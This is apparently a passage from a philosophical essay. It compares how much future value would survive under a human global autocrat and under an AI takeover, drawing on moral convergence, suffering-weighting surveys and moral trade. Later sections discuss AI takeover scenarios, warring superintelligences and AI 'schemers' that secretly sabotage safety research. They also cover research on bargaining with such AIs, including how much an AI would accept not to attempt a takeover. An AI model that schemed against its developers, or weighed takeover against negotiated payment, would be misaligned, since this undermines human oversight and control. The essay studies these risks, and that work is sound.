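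That explanation doesn't work for Australia and Pakistan, which started close together and moved in opposite directions. Between the first survey in each country and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

These figures don't measure reflection. Values can change because of schools, migration, government campaigns or resentment of foreign influence, and people can keep their values without thinking about them. The survey data count against the idea that trade, travel and mass media will make human values converge without anyone trying, but they don't show where Australians and Pakistanis would end up if they thought their values through.

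The data also give a reason to care which human becomes an autocrat. He would probably begin with values typical of his own country, and on some questions these are now further from the world average than they were forty years ago. Unless he reflected, he would rule people in other countries according to those values.

### Whether moral progress will continue

The strongest historical argument for convergence is that people have changed their minds about important things. They came to agree that slavery is wrong, which gave Smith hope of convergence, and attitudes to women, civil rights and democracy have also improved in much of the world. If better reasoning caused these changes, still better reasoning might complete the convergence.

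MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought think this is weak evidence. Their first objection is that we are bound to see history as progress, because we judge the past by the values it produced. Someone whose society had moved towards strict obedience over the past three centuries would look back and see progress too.

The argument therefore depends on what caused the changes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list several possible causes other than reflection. Liberal values may have spread because of who won major conflicts. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once AI systems do all the work. Or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely.

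Pressure from outsiders can change sincere beliefs as well as behaviour. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government campaigned to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Even Smith's slavery example is less clear than it seems, because many countries abolished slavery partly under pressure from Britain.

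A less circular way to look for progress is to ask whether people who understand both sides of a question usually change their minds in the same direction. Today many people give up prejudices after getting to know those they were prejudiced against, and good information seems to have the opposite effect less often. This pattern is better evidence of convergence than modern people's approval of modern values, but social pressure could also produce it, since people who move in the unpopular direction may keep quiet.

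Second, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people overlook ways in which the world has become worse by their own standards. Factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, could also regret the shift to smaller families. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Many readers won't see this as a loss, which illustrates how differently people would judge the same history.

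Their third objection is that the causes of past progress may not be enough to resolve the remaining questions. Workers, women and colonised peoples won better treatment largely by organising, striking and protesting. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. Developers might design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain about it, even if it is wrong.

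This objection is especially serious when comparing AI and human rulers, because neither an autocrat with loyal AI systems nor an AI that had seized power would need people's cooperation. Strikes and protests would therefore lose most of their effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that we can infer much from what people agree on now. Nearly everyone wants more health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people could still disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

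They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. They suggest that humanity has walked about ten metres. The comparison works only if the ground is flat. If the land slopes down to a single valley, walkers who set off in different directions could still meet at the bottom, and after only ten metres they would find it hard to tell whether they will.

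## Agreement about suffering and disagreement about positive goods

Values might also converge only in part. Ruth and Omar, the two utilitarians who wanted to fill their galaxies with different kinds of bliss, would both be horrified by a galaxy full of torture. Perhaps most minds that reflected well would agree that intense suffering is bad, even if they never agreed about which good things are worth creating.

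If so, a ruler who reflected and acted on the result might still waste nearly all of the future by our standards, but would be unlikely to make it worse than extinction. The worst futures would come from rulers who refused to reflect, or who still wanted others to suffer after reflecting.

### Why suffering might be easier to agree about

Someone with a severe burn doesn't need a theory of value to conclude that the pain is bad. One argument for broad convergence is that having a good experience can convince a mind that the experience is good. If so, agony should be at least as effective at convincing a mind that agony is bad. Recognizing this also requires very little shared background. An alien could learn what is bad about agony from its own agony, but it might never understand why humans value music.

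Positive goods are also harder to agree about because there are so many possible ones. Ruth and Omar must pick the same experience from a trillion candidates to agree on the best use of a galaxy. They only have to leave out all the bad experiences to agree on avoiding suffering, and a galaxy without any agony suits them both even if they disagree about which kind is worst.

This explains why an agreement about suffering would be easy to act on, but not why every mind would join it. An AI that feels nothing could know every fact about pain and still be indifferent to it. A human, or an AI that can suffer, might object only to their own suffering.

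People who believe in retribution are a harder case. They want wrongdoers to feel pain because they know it feels terrible. Sadists also rely on their victims hating what happens to them. Knowing how pain feels may lead every mind to conclude that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but this is different from concluding that nobody should feel it.

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could object that the argument from experience works just as well for happiness. If a mind can learn that agony is bad by experiencing it, it should be able to learn that bliss is good in the same way. Even if everyone accepted both claims, they could still disagree about how much bliss makes up for a given amount of agony.

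### How much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering

Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, and other suffering-focused views fall in between. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* suggests that happiness and suffering may be in some sense orthogonal, so more of one doesn't cancel the other. It asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme, unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings, even if they were a small minority.

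Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument that some suffering is too deep for any amount of well-being to compensate for. Roughly, the premises are that adding a population of happy lives makes things worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them, and that some number of lives of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. It seems to follow that this number of lives of agony would outweigh any number of happy ones.

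A classical utilitarian can reject the claim about agony and say that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than any given number of terrible ones. Many people find that hard to believe. But it is also hard to believe that a fixed number of terrible lives would make a flourishing civilisation, however large, not worth having.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online to make such trade-offs. In one experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some participants read that everyone in it was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Others read that each person's life mixed the two. Both groups then said what percentage of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not.

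The table gives the average answers about people from this experiment and two others. The last column is the ratio of happy to unhappy people that each average implies.

| Happiness and suffering described as | Happy people required | Happy per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme, like love and torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme, on a scale from −100 to 100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild, on the same scale | 65% | 1.8 |
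| Mild, and exactly equal in intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

Participants may have required more happiness because they imagined torture as more intense than falling in love. The experiment in the last row therefore required them to accept that anyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of each, taken together, as neutral. On average they still wanted more happiness than suffering, but the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, weighing happiness and suffering equally or almost equally.

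The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it.

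People's answers are much more lopsided when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. The paper describes a pilot study in which the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person similarly intense pleasure. The least pleasure anyone would accept was 800 minutes. But refusing to press the button may reflect a rule against hurting people rather than a belief that pain is 800 times as important as pleasure.

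These surveys support only part of the hypothesis. People generally count suffering against a world, but they differ widely on how much happiness would outweigh it, and even their agreement that suffering is bad has odd exceptions. In other experiments, participants preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised its average happiness. When Caviola and colleagues prompted participants to reflect, the preference for the population with the better total happiness grew stronger, which is weak evidence that reflection might correct such judgements.

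A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* wonders what philosophers should learn from averages that look inconsistent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws the conclusion in its title from the same data. A ratio of 3 to 1 doesn't support this priority by itself, because it also depends on how likely the worst futures are and how much suffering they would contain.

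### Malevolent humans

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about leaders who are unusually manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had men hanged with piano wire for plotting to kill him, and according to Albert Speer he repeatedly watched the film of their deaths. A global dictator who also enjoyed cruelty would have nobody left to restrain him.

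Such people may also be more likely to gain power, because many are obsessed with it and some of their traits help them get it. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous are those with enough self-control to seem selfless. But they acknowledge that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They also mention autocrats who did much better, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev.

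Reflection might reform some malevolent rulers. As *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes, some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could. Others endorse their urges and regard empathy as weakness, so reflection that made their values more coherent might remove what little sympathy they had.

A ruler who isn't a sadist may still want people to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, see their opponents as irredeemably evil, and will use any means against them. Many act from sincere moral conviction and, according to the essay, might keep their values even after idealized reflection.

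The essay reports a six-country survey on eternal punishment. Of the 3,082 participants, 1,084 met the conditions for inclusion in the analysis. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14 per cent of the sample agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, said the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25 per cent gave all three answers.

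These figures are alarming, but I doubt that nearly so many people would build a hell if they could. The questions were abstract, the participants came from online panels, and many gave inconsistent answers. Still, the results count against the idea that nearly everyone already agrees about suffering. Agreement that hell should exist also correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26–0.37), so an autocrat may be more likely than the average person to hold this view.

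### Indifferent and warring AIs

Davidson is probably right that an AI with alien goals would have no interest in making anyone suffer, though an AI might still learn vengefulness from human writing. The main danger is that an AI with alien goals would cause suffering because it didn't care whether anyone suffered.

Factory farming shows how bad indifference can be. Very few people want chickens to suffer, but billions of chickens suffer because this makes meat cheap. A commenter on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that hurting AI systems might similarly be the most effective way to control them. An AI that had taken over could have the same reason to hurt the systems that worked for it. If those systems can feel, their suffering would grow with the economy.

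In reply, the essay's author agrees that such by-products are dangerous but worries more about agents who want suffering for its own sake, because what powerful agents intrinsically want will increasingly determine what the universe contains. This is a good reason to fear a sadist more than an indifferent ruler with the same resources. But an indifferent AI might cause more suffering in total if painful methods were even slightly more efficient and it used them everywhere.

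An autocrat's economy would also run on AI systems, and he might care no more about their welfare than most people care about chickens. Indifference could therefore cause harm under either ruler. Unlike an indifferent AI, an autocrat might be deliberately cruel, but he might also have some sympathy.

Conflict is a further danger if several AI systems with different goals take power together. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that warring superintelligences could cause suffering beyond anything people have imagined, and that wars in space could last extraordinarily long. Agents might also threaten to create suffering when bargaining. These risks depend mainly on how many rulers there are, since a lone AI or a lone autocrat would have nobody to fight on Earth.

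### Whether a secure autocrat would be less cruel

Dictators use cruelty to deter rebels, extract information and frighten rivals. As Davidson argues, a ruler with loyal AI systems and no rivals would have less need of it.

The same security would remove the restraints on a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or thought that justice demanded it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the torture in Nazi and Soviet camps often went beyond what deterrence or control required. Hitler's hanging of plotters may have discouraged others, but rewatching the film of the hangings did not make him safer. So we would expect security to reduce the cruelty of an ambitious, unsentimental ruler, but not that of a sadist or a fanatic. It might not reduce a paranoid ruler's cruelty either, since he might not believe he was safe.

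History is a poor guide here, because no dictator has ever been completely secure. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and tormenting that many people forever, like keeping everyone alive, might take only a minuscule share of the resources within reach. A sadist who wanted to watch his enemies suffer would have little use for the rest. To spend even 1 per cent of all resources on suffering, a ruler would have to create new victims or apply harsh standards to an enormous future population.

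### When suffering reverses the ranking

Suppose an autocrat puts 40 per cent of resources to good use, spends 1 per cent on causing suffering, and wastes the rest, while an AI puts 10 per cent to good use and spends 0.1 per cent on causing suffering. The autocrat's 1 per cent can be an average, such as a one-in-fifty chance of an autocrat who spends half the resources on causing suffering.

Let w be the number of units of good that one unit of suffering cancels, with a unit being whatever a given amount of resources produces. Then

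- v_H = 0.40 − 0.01w
- v_A = 0.10 − 0.001w

The autocracy and the AI takeover have equal value when w = 0.30/0.009, or about 33, and the takeover is better only when w is higher.

| w | v_H | v_A | Lost to autocracy | Lost to AI takeover | Loss ratio | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.099 | 61% | 90% | 1.48 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.097 | 63% | 90% | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| 33.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 93% | 93% | 1 | 0 |
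| 100 | −0.6 | 0 | 160% | 100% | 0.63 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | −9.6 | −0.9 | 1,060% | 190% | 0.18 | −8.7 |
| 10,000 | −99.6 | −9.9 | 10,060% | 1,090% | 0.11 | −89.7 |

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* calls a person's exchange rate, w here, the normative goods-to-bads ratio. It pairs this with the ratio of bads to goods that she expects, which is 1/40 for the autocrat and 1/100 for the AI. A future is worse than nothing when the product of the two ratios is above 1, which means w is above 40 for the autocrat or above 100 for the AI. If w is between 40 and 100, only the autocracy is worse than extinction.

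Extinction loses 100 per cent of the best future's value, so any future worse than extinction loses more. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as a future with a value near zero. When w is 100, the AI takeover fits that definition, while the autocracy is much worse.

Loss ratios become misleading once losses pass 100 per cent. When w is 100, the loss ratio is about 0.63. The ratio would be the same if the AI retained 0.5 of the value and the autocrat 0.2, but both of those futures would be well worth having. Between w = 1,000 and w = 10,000, the loss ratio falls only from 0.18 to 0.11, while the value gap becomes ten times as large. The ratio can never fall below 0.1, because the AI causes a tenth as much suffering as the autocrat.

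For a strict negative utilitarian, even the value gap is undefined. She thinks the best future is no better than extinction, so she can't use the distance between them as a unit. She can still compare the amounts of suffering directly and would prefer the AI.

A w of 33 means requiring about 97 per cent of people to be happy, which is far above the average answers in the surveys. A typical participant would therefore prefer the autocrat in this example. But w also depends on how much agony or bliss a given amount of energy can produce. If future technology could make agony 40 times as intense as bliss for the same energy, someone who weighed them equally would have a w of 40 and prefer the AI. If bliss took less energy to produce than equally intense agony, her w would be below 1.

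The threshold is also very sensitive to the amounts of good and suffering that each ruler produces, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | AI is better when w is above |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| AI causes no suffering | 30 |
| AI puts 0.5% into suffering | 60 |
| AI puts 2% into suffering | never |
| Autocrat puts 0.2% into suffering | 300 |
| AI puts 30% to good use | 11 |
| Autocrat puts 0.1% to good use, AI 0.01% | 0.1 |

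In the last row, neither ruler produces much that the rest of us value, as we would expect if minds don't converge on positive goods. The autocrat still does ten times as much good as the AI, but the difference is only 0.09 per cent of resources, and he puts an extra 0.9 per cent into suffering. Even someone who thought suffering a fifth as important as happiness would therefore prefer the AI. When minds agree so little about what is good, the comparison depends almost entirely on which ruler causes more suffering.

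## Moral trade and compromise when reflection does not converge

Minds that never agree about what is good can still make deals. If each cares most about something the other barely values, both may get nearly everything they want, so a future without convergence could turn out well by many different standards. But a deal needs at least two parties with something to offer, and after an AI takeover or under a human autocracy there may be only one such party.

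### How a moral trade works

Ord (2015) imagines two friends in *Moral Trade*. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. He likes vegetarian food, so he makes only a small sacrifice to get several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither would have done as much for the other's cause without it.

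People with directly opposed views can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. In that case, Rebecca thinks the two original donations are worth a net $500 to her campaign. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

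Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is lack of trust. Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal, though regular checks, or a deposit that he loses if he cheats, would help. She would find it much harder to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it, hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

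### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought apply the idea to the whole reachable universe. In their example, most people want a happy, free and prosperous future of a fairly familiar kind, while a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and the utilitarians could settle every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

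Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach and the utilitarians are 1 per cent of the population. If everyone gets an equal share, the utilitarians receive 10 million galaxies. Under the deal they receive almost a hundred times as many, and the majority give up very little that they care about.

This works because the two groups have different priorities. Differences about location, timing or risk would also create opportunities to trade. Someone who wants to benefit people alive today could sell her claim on the distant future to someone who doesn't mind waiting. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse thinks people who want the future to stay recognisably human might also be able to trade with people who would welcome very different successors.

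Two groups can also gain by making something they both value. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If this society achieved 90 per cent of what either group could have achieved with all the resources, both groups would do better than if they divided the resources equally, which would give each only 50 per cent.

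Advanced AI could remove some of the obstacles that Ord describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it could make contracts unbreakable and search through enormous numbers of possible deals with little effort. But a majority could still forbid what a minority values most. Most rich countries criminalise MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though a minority values them highly, and a future majority might similarly ban the experiences that utilitarians consider best.

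### When everyone wants every galaxy

The Milky Way deal depends on most people caring little about resources beyond one galaxy. Someone who values resources linearly would still want more, because the millionth galaxy is worth as much to her as the first.

Suppose Ruth wants to fill galaxies with serenity, Omar wants to fill them with ecstasy, and both value galaxies linearly. Neither cares where a galaxy is, so every galaxy that one gains is a loss to the other. A compromise experience would be better than an equal split only if Ruth found it more than half as good as serenity and Omar found it more than half as good as ecstasy. If only very specific experiences come close to the best, a mixture might be worth 1 per cent as much to each of them as their favourite experience, and they would do better to divide the galaxies.

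Similar values can even make trade harder. In an example from MacAskill's series, Annie and Bob both care about worship but want to worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common, but each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, since no act of worship would satisfy them both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect linear preferences to become more common, both through reflection and because great wealth satisfies other desires first. The timing of a deal therefore matters, since a person today might gladly trade her claim on distant galaxies for a long and comfortable life, but may want the galaxies too once she has that life.

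### Ten in N

If the correct view is linear, and linear views gain little by trading with one another, the correct view will get roughly the share of resources that its supporters hold among people with linear preferences. As a rough guess at this share, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear.

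If all the altruists have linear preferences, this amounts to guessing that one person in ten has such preferences. With N = 100, a typical group of 1,000 people would include 10 altruists, 90 people who want endless resources for other reasons, and 900 who are more easily satisfied.

Now suppose every altruist holds the correct view. Everyone starts with an equal share, and the 900 sell their claims on distant galaxies for things they want nearer home. Each of the 10 altruists and 90 others buys the same amount of these claims, so the altruists end up with about 10 per cent of all resources. The world then gets about 10 per cent of the best achievable future's value, even if the people with linear preferences gain nothing from trading with one another.

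A randomly chosen autocrat has a 1 per cent chance of being an altruist. If autocrats who are not altruists produce nothing of value, v_H is 0.01, a tenth of the value the plural world retains.

All of this advantage comes from the altruists buying out easily satisfied people. Without those sales, the altruists would keep only their original 1 per cent of resources, which on a linear view is worth the same as a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything. The figures also depend on the altruists agreeing. If only one altruist in ten reaches the correct view, the plural world retains 1 per cent and the autocracy 0.1 per cent.

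### One ruler or several

An autocrat can take whatever others might have offered him. But a randomly chosen autocrat has a 90 per cent chance of being easily satisfied, and he might then let everyone else divide the galaxies he didn't want. If they traded as before, about 10 per cent of the value would survive. v_H would be 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, the same as in the plural world, if every easily satisfied autocrat allowed this, and 0.055 if half did.

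But the autocrat would have a strong reason to refuse, because people who owned a billion galaxies could eventually overthrow him. People who seize power are also less likely than average to be altruists or to be easily satisfied.

If all members of a ruling group keep some real power, they have to bargain with each other. Suppose k randomly chosen people share power equally, and easily satisfied members let the others have the distant galaxies. Each member has a 10% chance of having linear preferences, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. In that case, altruists hold on average a tenth of the claims to those galaxies, so the expected value retained is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

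The correct view might instead be one that a tiny share of resources could satisfy. A single supporter in the group could then probably get nearly everything she wanted, so the important quantity is the chance that the group includes at least one. If 1 in 100 people hold the view, that chance is 1 − 0.99ᵏ for a group of k people.

| People who share power (k) | Value retained if the correct view is linear | Value retained if it is easily satisfied |
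|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | almost 100% |

On these illustrative numbers, a council of nine, like the one in the story about Apex AI, achieves more than half of what a plural world would achieve if the correct view is linear, but less than a tenth if the view is easily satisfied. Concentrated power therefore does the most damage to values that would take few resources to satisfy. Real ruling groups would probably do worse than the table's figures, because a leader tends to choose colleagues who think like him, and nine people with the same outlook have no more variety to bargain over than one person.

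Rivals who fear losing everything might agree in advance to share power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining complete dominance through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

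Both sides would prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has at least an 8 per cent chance of winning. Once one side is almost certain to win, it no longer has a reason to agree, so the deal should be made while the outcome is still in doubt. The deal would also have to hold when one side realises that it could win by breaking it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and monitor each other, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage through a single violation. Past arms control treaties worked in a similar way, but AI progress might be too fast or too easy to hide for this to work again.

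### Bargaining with AI before a takeover

An AI that had taken over would, like a human autocrat, need nothing from other people. If its wants were limited, it might leave them some galaxies, but AIs with limited wants have less reason to seize power.

The table compares rulers who have nobody to bargain with. I assume galaxies a ruler leaves to other people keep 10 per cent of their potential value, as in the plural world. The probabilities are illustrative.

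| Ruler | Holds the correct view | Is easily satisfied | Leaves the rest to others, if easily satisfied | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random person | 1% | 90% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Person ruthless enough to seize power | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 1.1% |
| AI that has taken over | 0.1% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the difference in the last two rows comes from how likely the ruler is to be easily satisfied. If AIs that take over were as likely to be easily satisfied as ruthless people are, the human's advantage would disappear.

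People have much more to offer an AI before it can take over. In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed paying misaligned AI systems to help make later ones safe. (A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers to gain power for its own goals.) AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker ones might have no better option. For example, a developer could promise resources to a schemer it has withdrawn from use in return for pointing out where it had sabotaged safety research.

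How much an AI would accept in exchange for not attempting a takeover depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, and would end up with 10,000 units of resources if it succeeded and 1 unit if it failed. An AI that values resources linearly would want about 2,000 units not to try. An AI that values the logarithm of its resources would accept a little over 10,000^0.2, or about 6 units. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, and a reader of *Making deals with early schemers* argues that failing to offer such small deals would waste a huge opportunity. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that developers could try to make AI systems risk-averse for this reason. If an AI's goals then went wrong, it would still be more likely to seek a deal than to attempt a takeover.

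*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains why deals with such AIs may fail. Both sides must have enough to gain, and each must find the other's promises credible. Generous terms can make up for some doubt, but there is no deal if either side has nothing to gain or no trust in the other's promises. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of the universe on humanity's behalf. AI could also improve so quickly that developers have little time between not needing a deal and having nothing adequate to offer.

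An AI also has good reason to doubt what people tell it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, so an AI may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. It suggests that companies publish a special phrase and use it only in messages they have checked are honest, and that they compensate AI systems that helped and were harmed as a result. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) also tries to solve the credibility problem. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon, such as payment for evidence of misalignment that people can check at once.

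These deals would make AI takeover less likely, but they wouldn't do much to raise v_A. People could ask an AI to promise them a share of the universe if it ever won, but by then nobody could make it keep the promise.

### Several AIs with different aims

If several AIs took power together, they would have reasons to bargain with one another, and people might benefit if one of them cared about human welfare. Suppose each AI independently has a 20 per cent chance of caring enough to secure a few galaxies for humanity. The chance that at least one AI cares this much is then 20 per cent with a single AI and about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) with five.

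The five may not be independent, though. Copies of one model count as a single party if they share the same values, and models trained on similar text may care about similar things. A reader of Redwood Research's blog notes that an AI might expect the values of misaligned AIs to converge on reflection. If those values did converge, the AIs would have little to trade, and five rulers would be no better for us than one. Another reader suggests varying the training data between generations so that successive AIs are less likely to share goals. An early AI would then have more reason to make deals with people, since it couldn't count on its successors to pursue its goals.

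Even if one of the AIs did buy humanity a few galaxies, they would be worth almost nothing on a linear view.

### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Both sides of a moral trade are glad to have met, but Bob may well think the world would have been better without Alice, whether or not he pays.

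The people with the best values may be the easiest to exploit. Someone who cares about every being that can suffer gives an extortionist many possible victims, and may be unwilling to make threats in return. Likewise, if only one of five AIs cared about humans, the other four could threaten us to put pressure on it.

Threats do the most harm when someone carries them out. Forethought calculates the value of a future that would be perfect except that executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources. If bad outcomes weigh the same as good ones, that future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they do harm. If bad outcomes weigh 100 times as much, the future is slightly worse than nothing.

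A plural world that starts at 10 per cent has much less value to lose. Threats on this scale reduce its value to 0.099 − 0.01w, where w is the weight of suffering relative to good. This value falls below the random autocrat's 1 per cent when w is above 8.9, and below zero when w is above 9.9. If threats use only 0.1 per cent of resources, the plural world stays ahead of the autocrat until w reaches about 90. Both comparisons with the autocrat assume that he causes no suffering. Many people who give extra weight to suffering would therefore want to know how common threats would be before choosing a plural world over a single ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into this closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

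Law is the most obvious protection. Most legal systems punish blackmail and let people escape contracts they signed under duress. But Forethought notes that no legal system has ruled out every threat that destroys value, perhaps because such threats are hard to define objectively. Unbreakable contracts could make matters worse, since Alice could use the same technology to bind herself to carrying out her threat.

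Potential victims could also commit to never giving in to threats, which would remove the reason to threaten them. This works only if the extortionist learns of the commitment before making one of her own, and believes it. Tobias Baumann has proposed "surrogate goals", which would make an agent care about preventing something harmless, so that an extortionist would threaten that instead of real suffering. For this to work, the extortionist would have to believe the agent cared about the substitute.

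A ban on extortion may be easiest to agree on early, before anyone knows who would gain from it. People don't yet know what they will value after reflection, so any of them might turn out to be Bob. An early agreement would need enforcement that could survive large changes in power.

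## How the ratio moves when the convergence assumptions change

Convergence, the ruler's willingness to reflect, the AI's starting values and trade all affect how much value would survive under an AI or an autocrat. A calculation that combines them can show which matter most and how much a guess would have to change to reverse the ranking. Several web searches found no published calculation of this kind for AI takeover and human autocracy, although one may exist. The main calculation below therefore uses illustrative inputs, which are not anyone's estimates.

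### The nearest published models

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the closest formal model in a supplement to *Better Futures*. They approximate the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability that we survive this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. "Survive" here means that nothing has happened to essentially guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value.

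If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future is worth 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising F by one percentage point adds 0.008, or eight times as much. One can also compare proportional improvements, such as removing 1 per cent of the risk of not surviving or 1 per cent of F's shortfall from its maximum. The table gives MacAskill and Trammell's results for several inputs.

| S | F | Gain from one more point of F, relative to S | Gain from removing 1% of F's shortfall, relative to S |
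|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

They consider all these inputs reasonable, but the answers range from "about equally important" to "nearly ten thousand times as important". The choice of measure alone changes the last answer by a factor of 99.

In the model, AI takeover and human autocracy can each count as surviving or not surviving, which MacAskill and Trammell admit is unintuitive. The model doesn't compare the two outcomes, but convergence helps determine how each is classified. With the illustrative values from the start of this comparison, both count as survival if convergence is broad, and neither does if there is none.

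MacAskill and Trammell considered separating human-controlled futures from the rest, which would have been closer to our question. They decided against it partly because the boundary is blurry, and partly because a future outside human control might still be worth a good deal. They even think some people should try to improve such futures. That is a good reason to estimate v_A separately rather than assume it is zero.

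Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares scenarios in which advanced AI arrives sooner or later, and separates how likely each scenario is from how much someone could achieve in it. One factor it describes as neglected is how valuable the future would be in each scenario if the risk of AI takeover were lower. We can compare scenarios in a similar way, varying the degree of convergence instead of the timeline.

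### Combining the three scenarios

Suppose we give broad convergence a credence of 0.3, human-only convergence 0.2 and no convergence 0.5. Human-only convergence gets the lowest credence because MacAskill and Moorhouse find it the least plausible. We use the same illustrative values of v_H and v_A as at the start of the comparison.

| Scenario | Credence | v_H | v_A | Value gap | Credence × gap | Share of total gap |
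|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convergence | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Human-only convergence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.098 | 76% |
| No convergence | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 | under 1% |

Multiplying each value by its credence and adding up gives

- v_H = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28
- v_A = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.15

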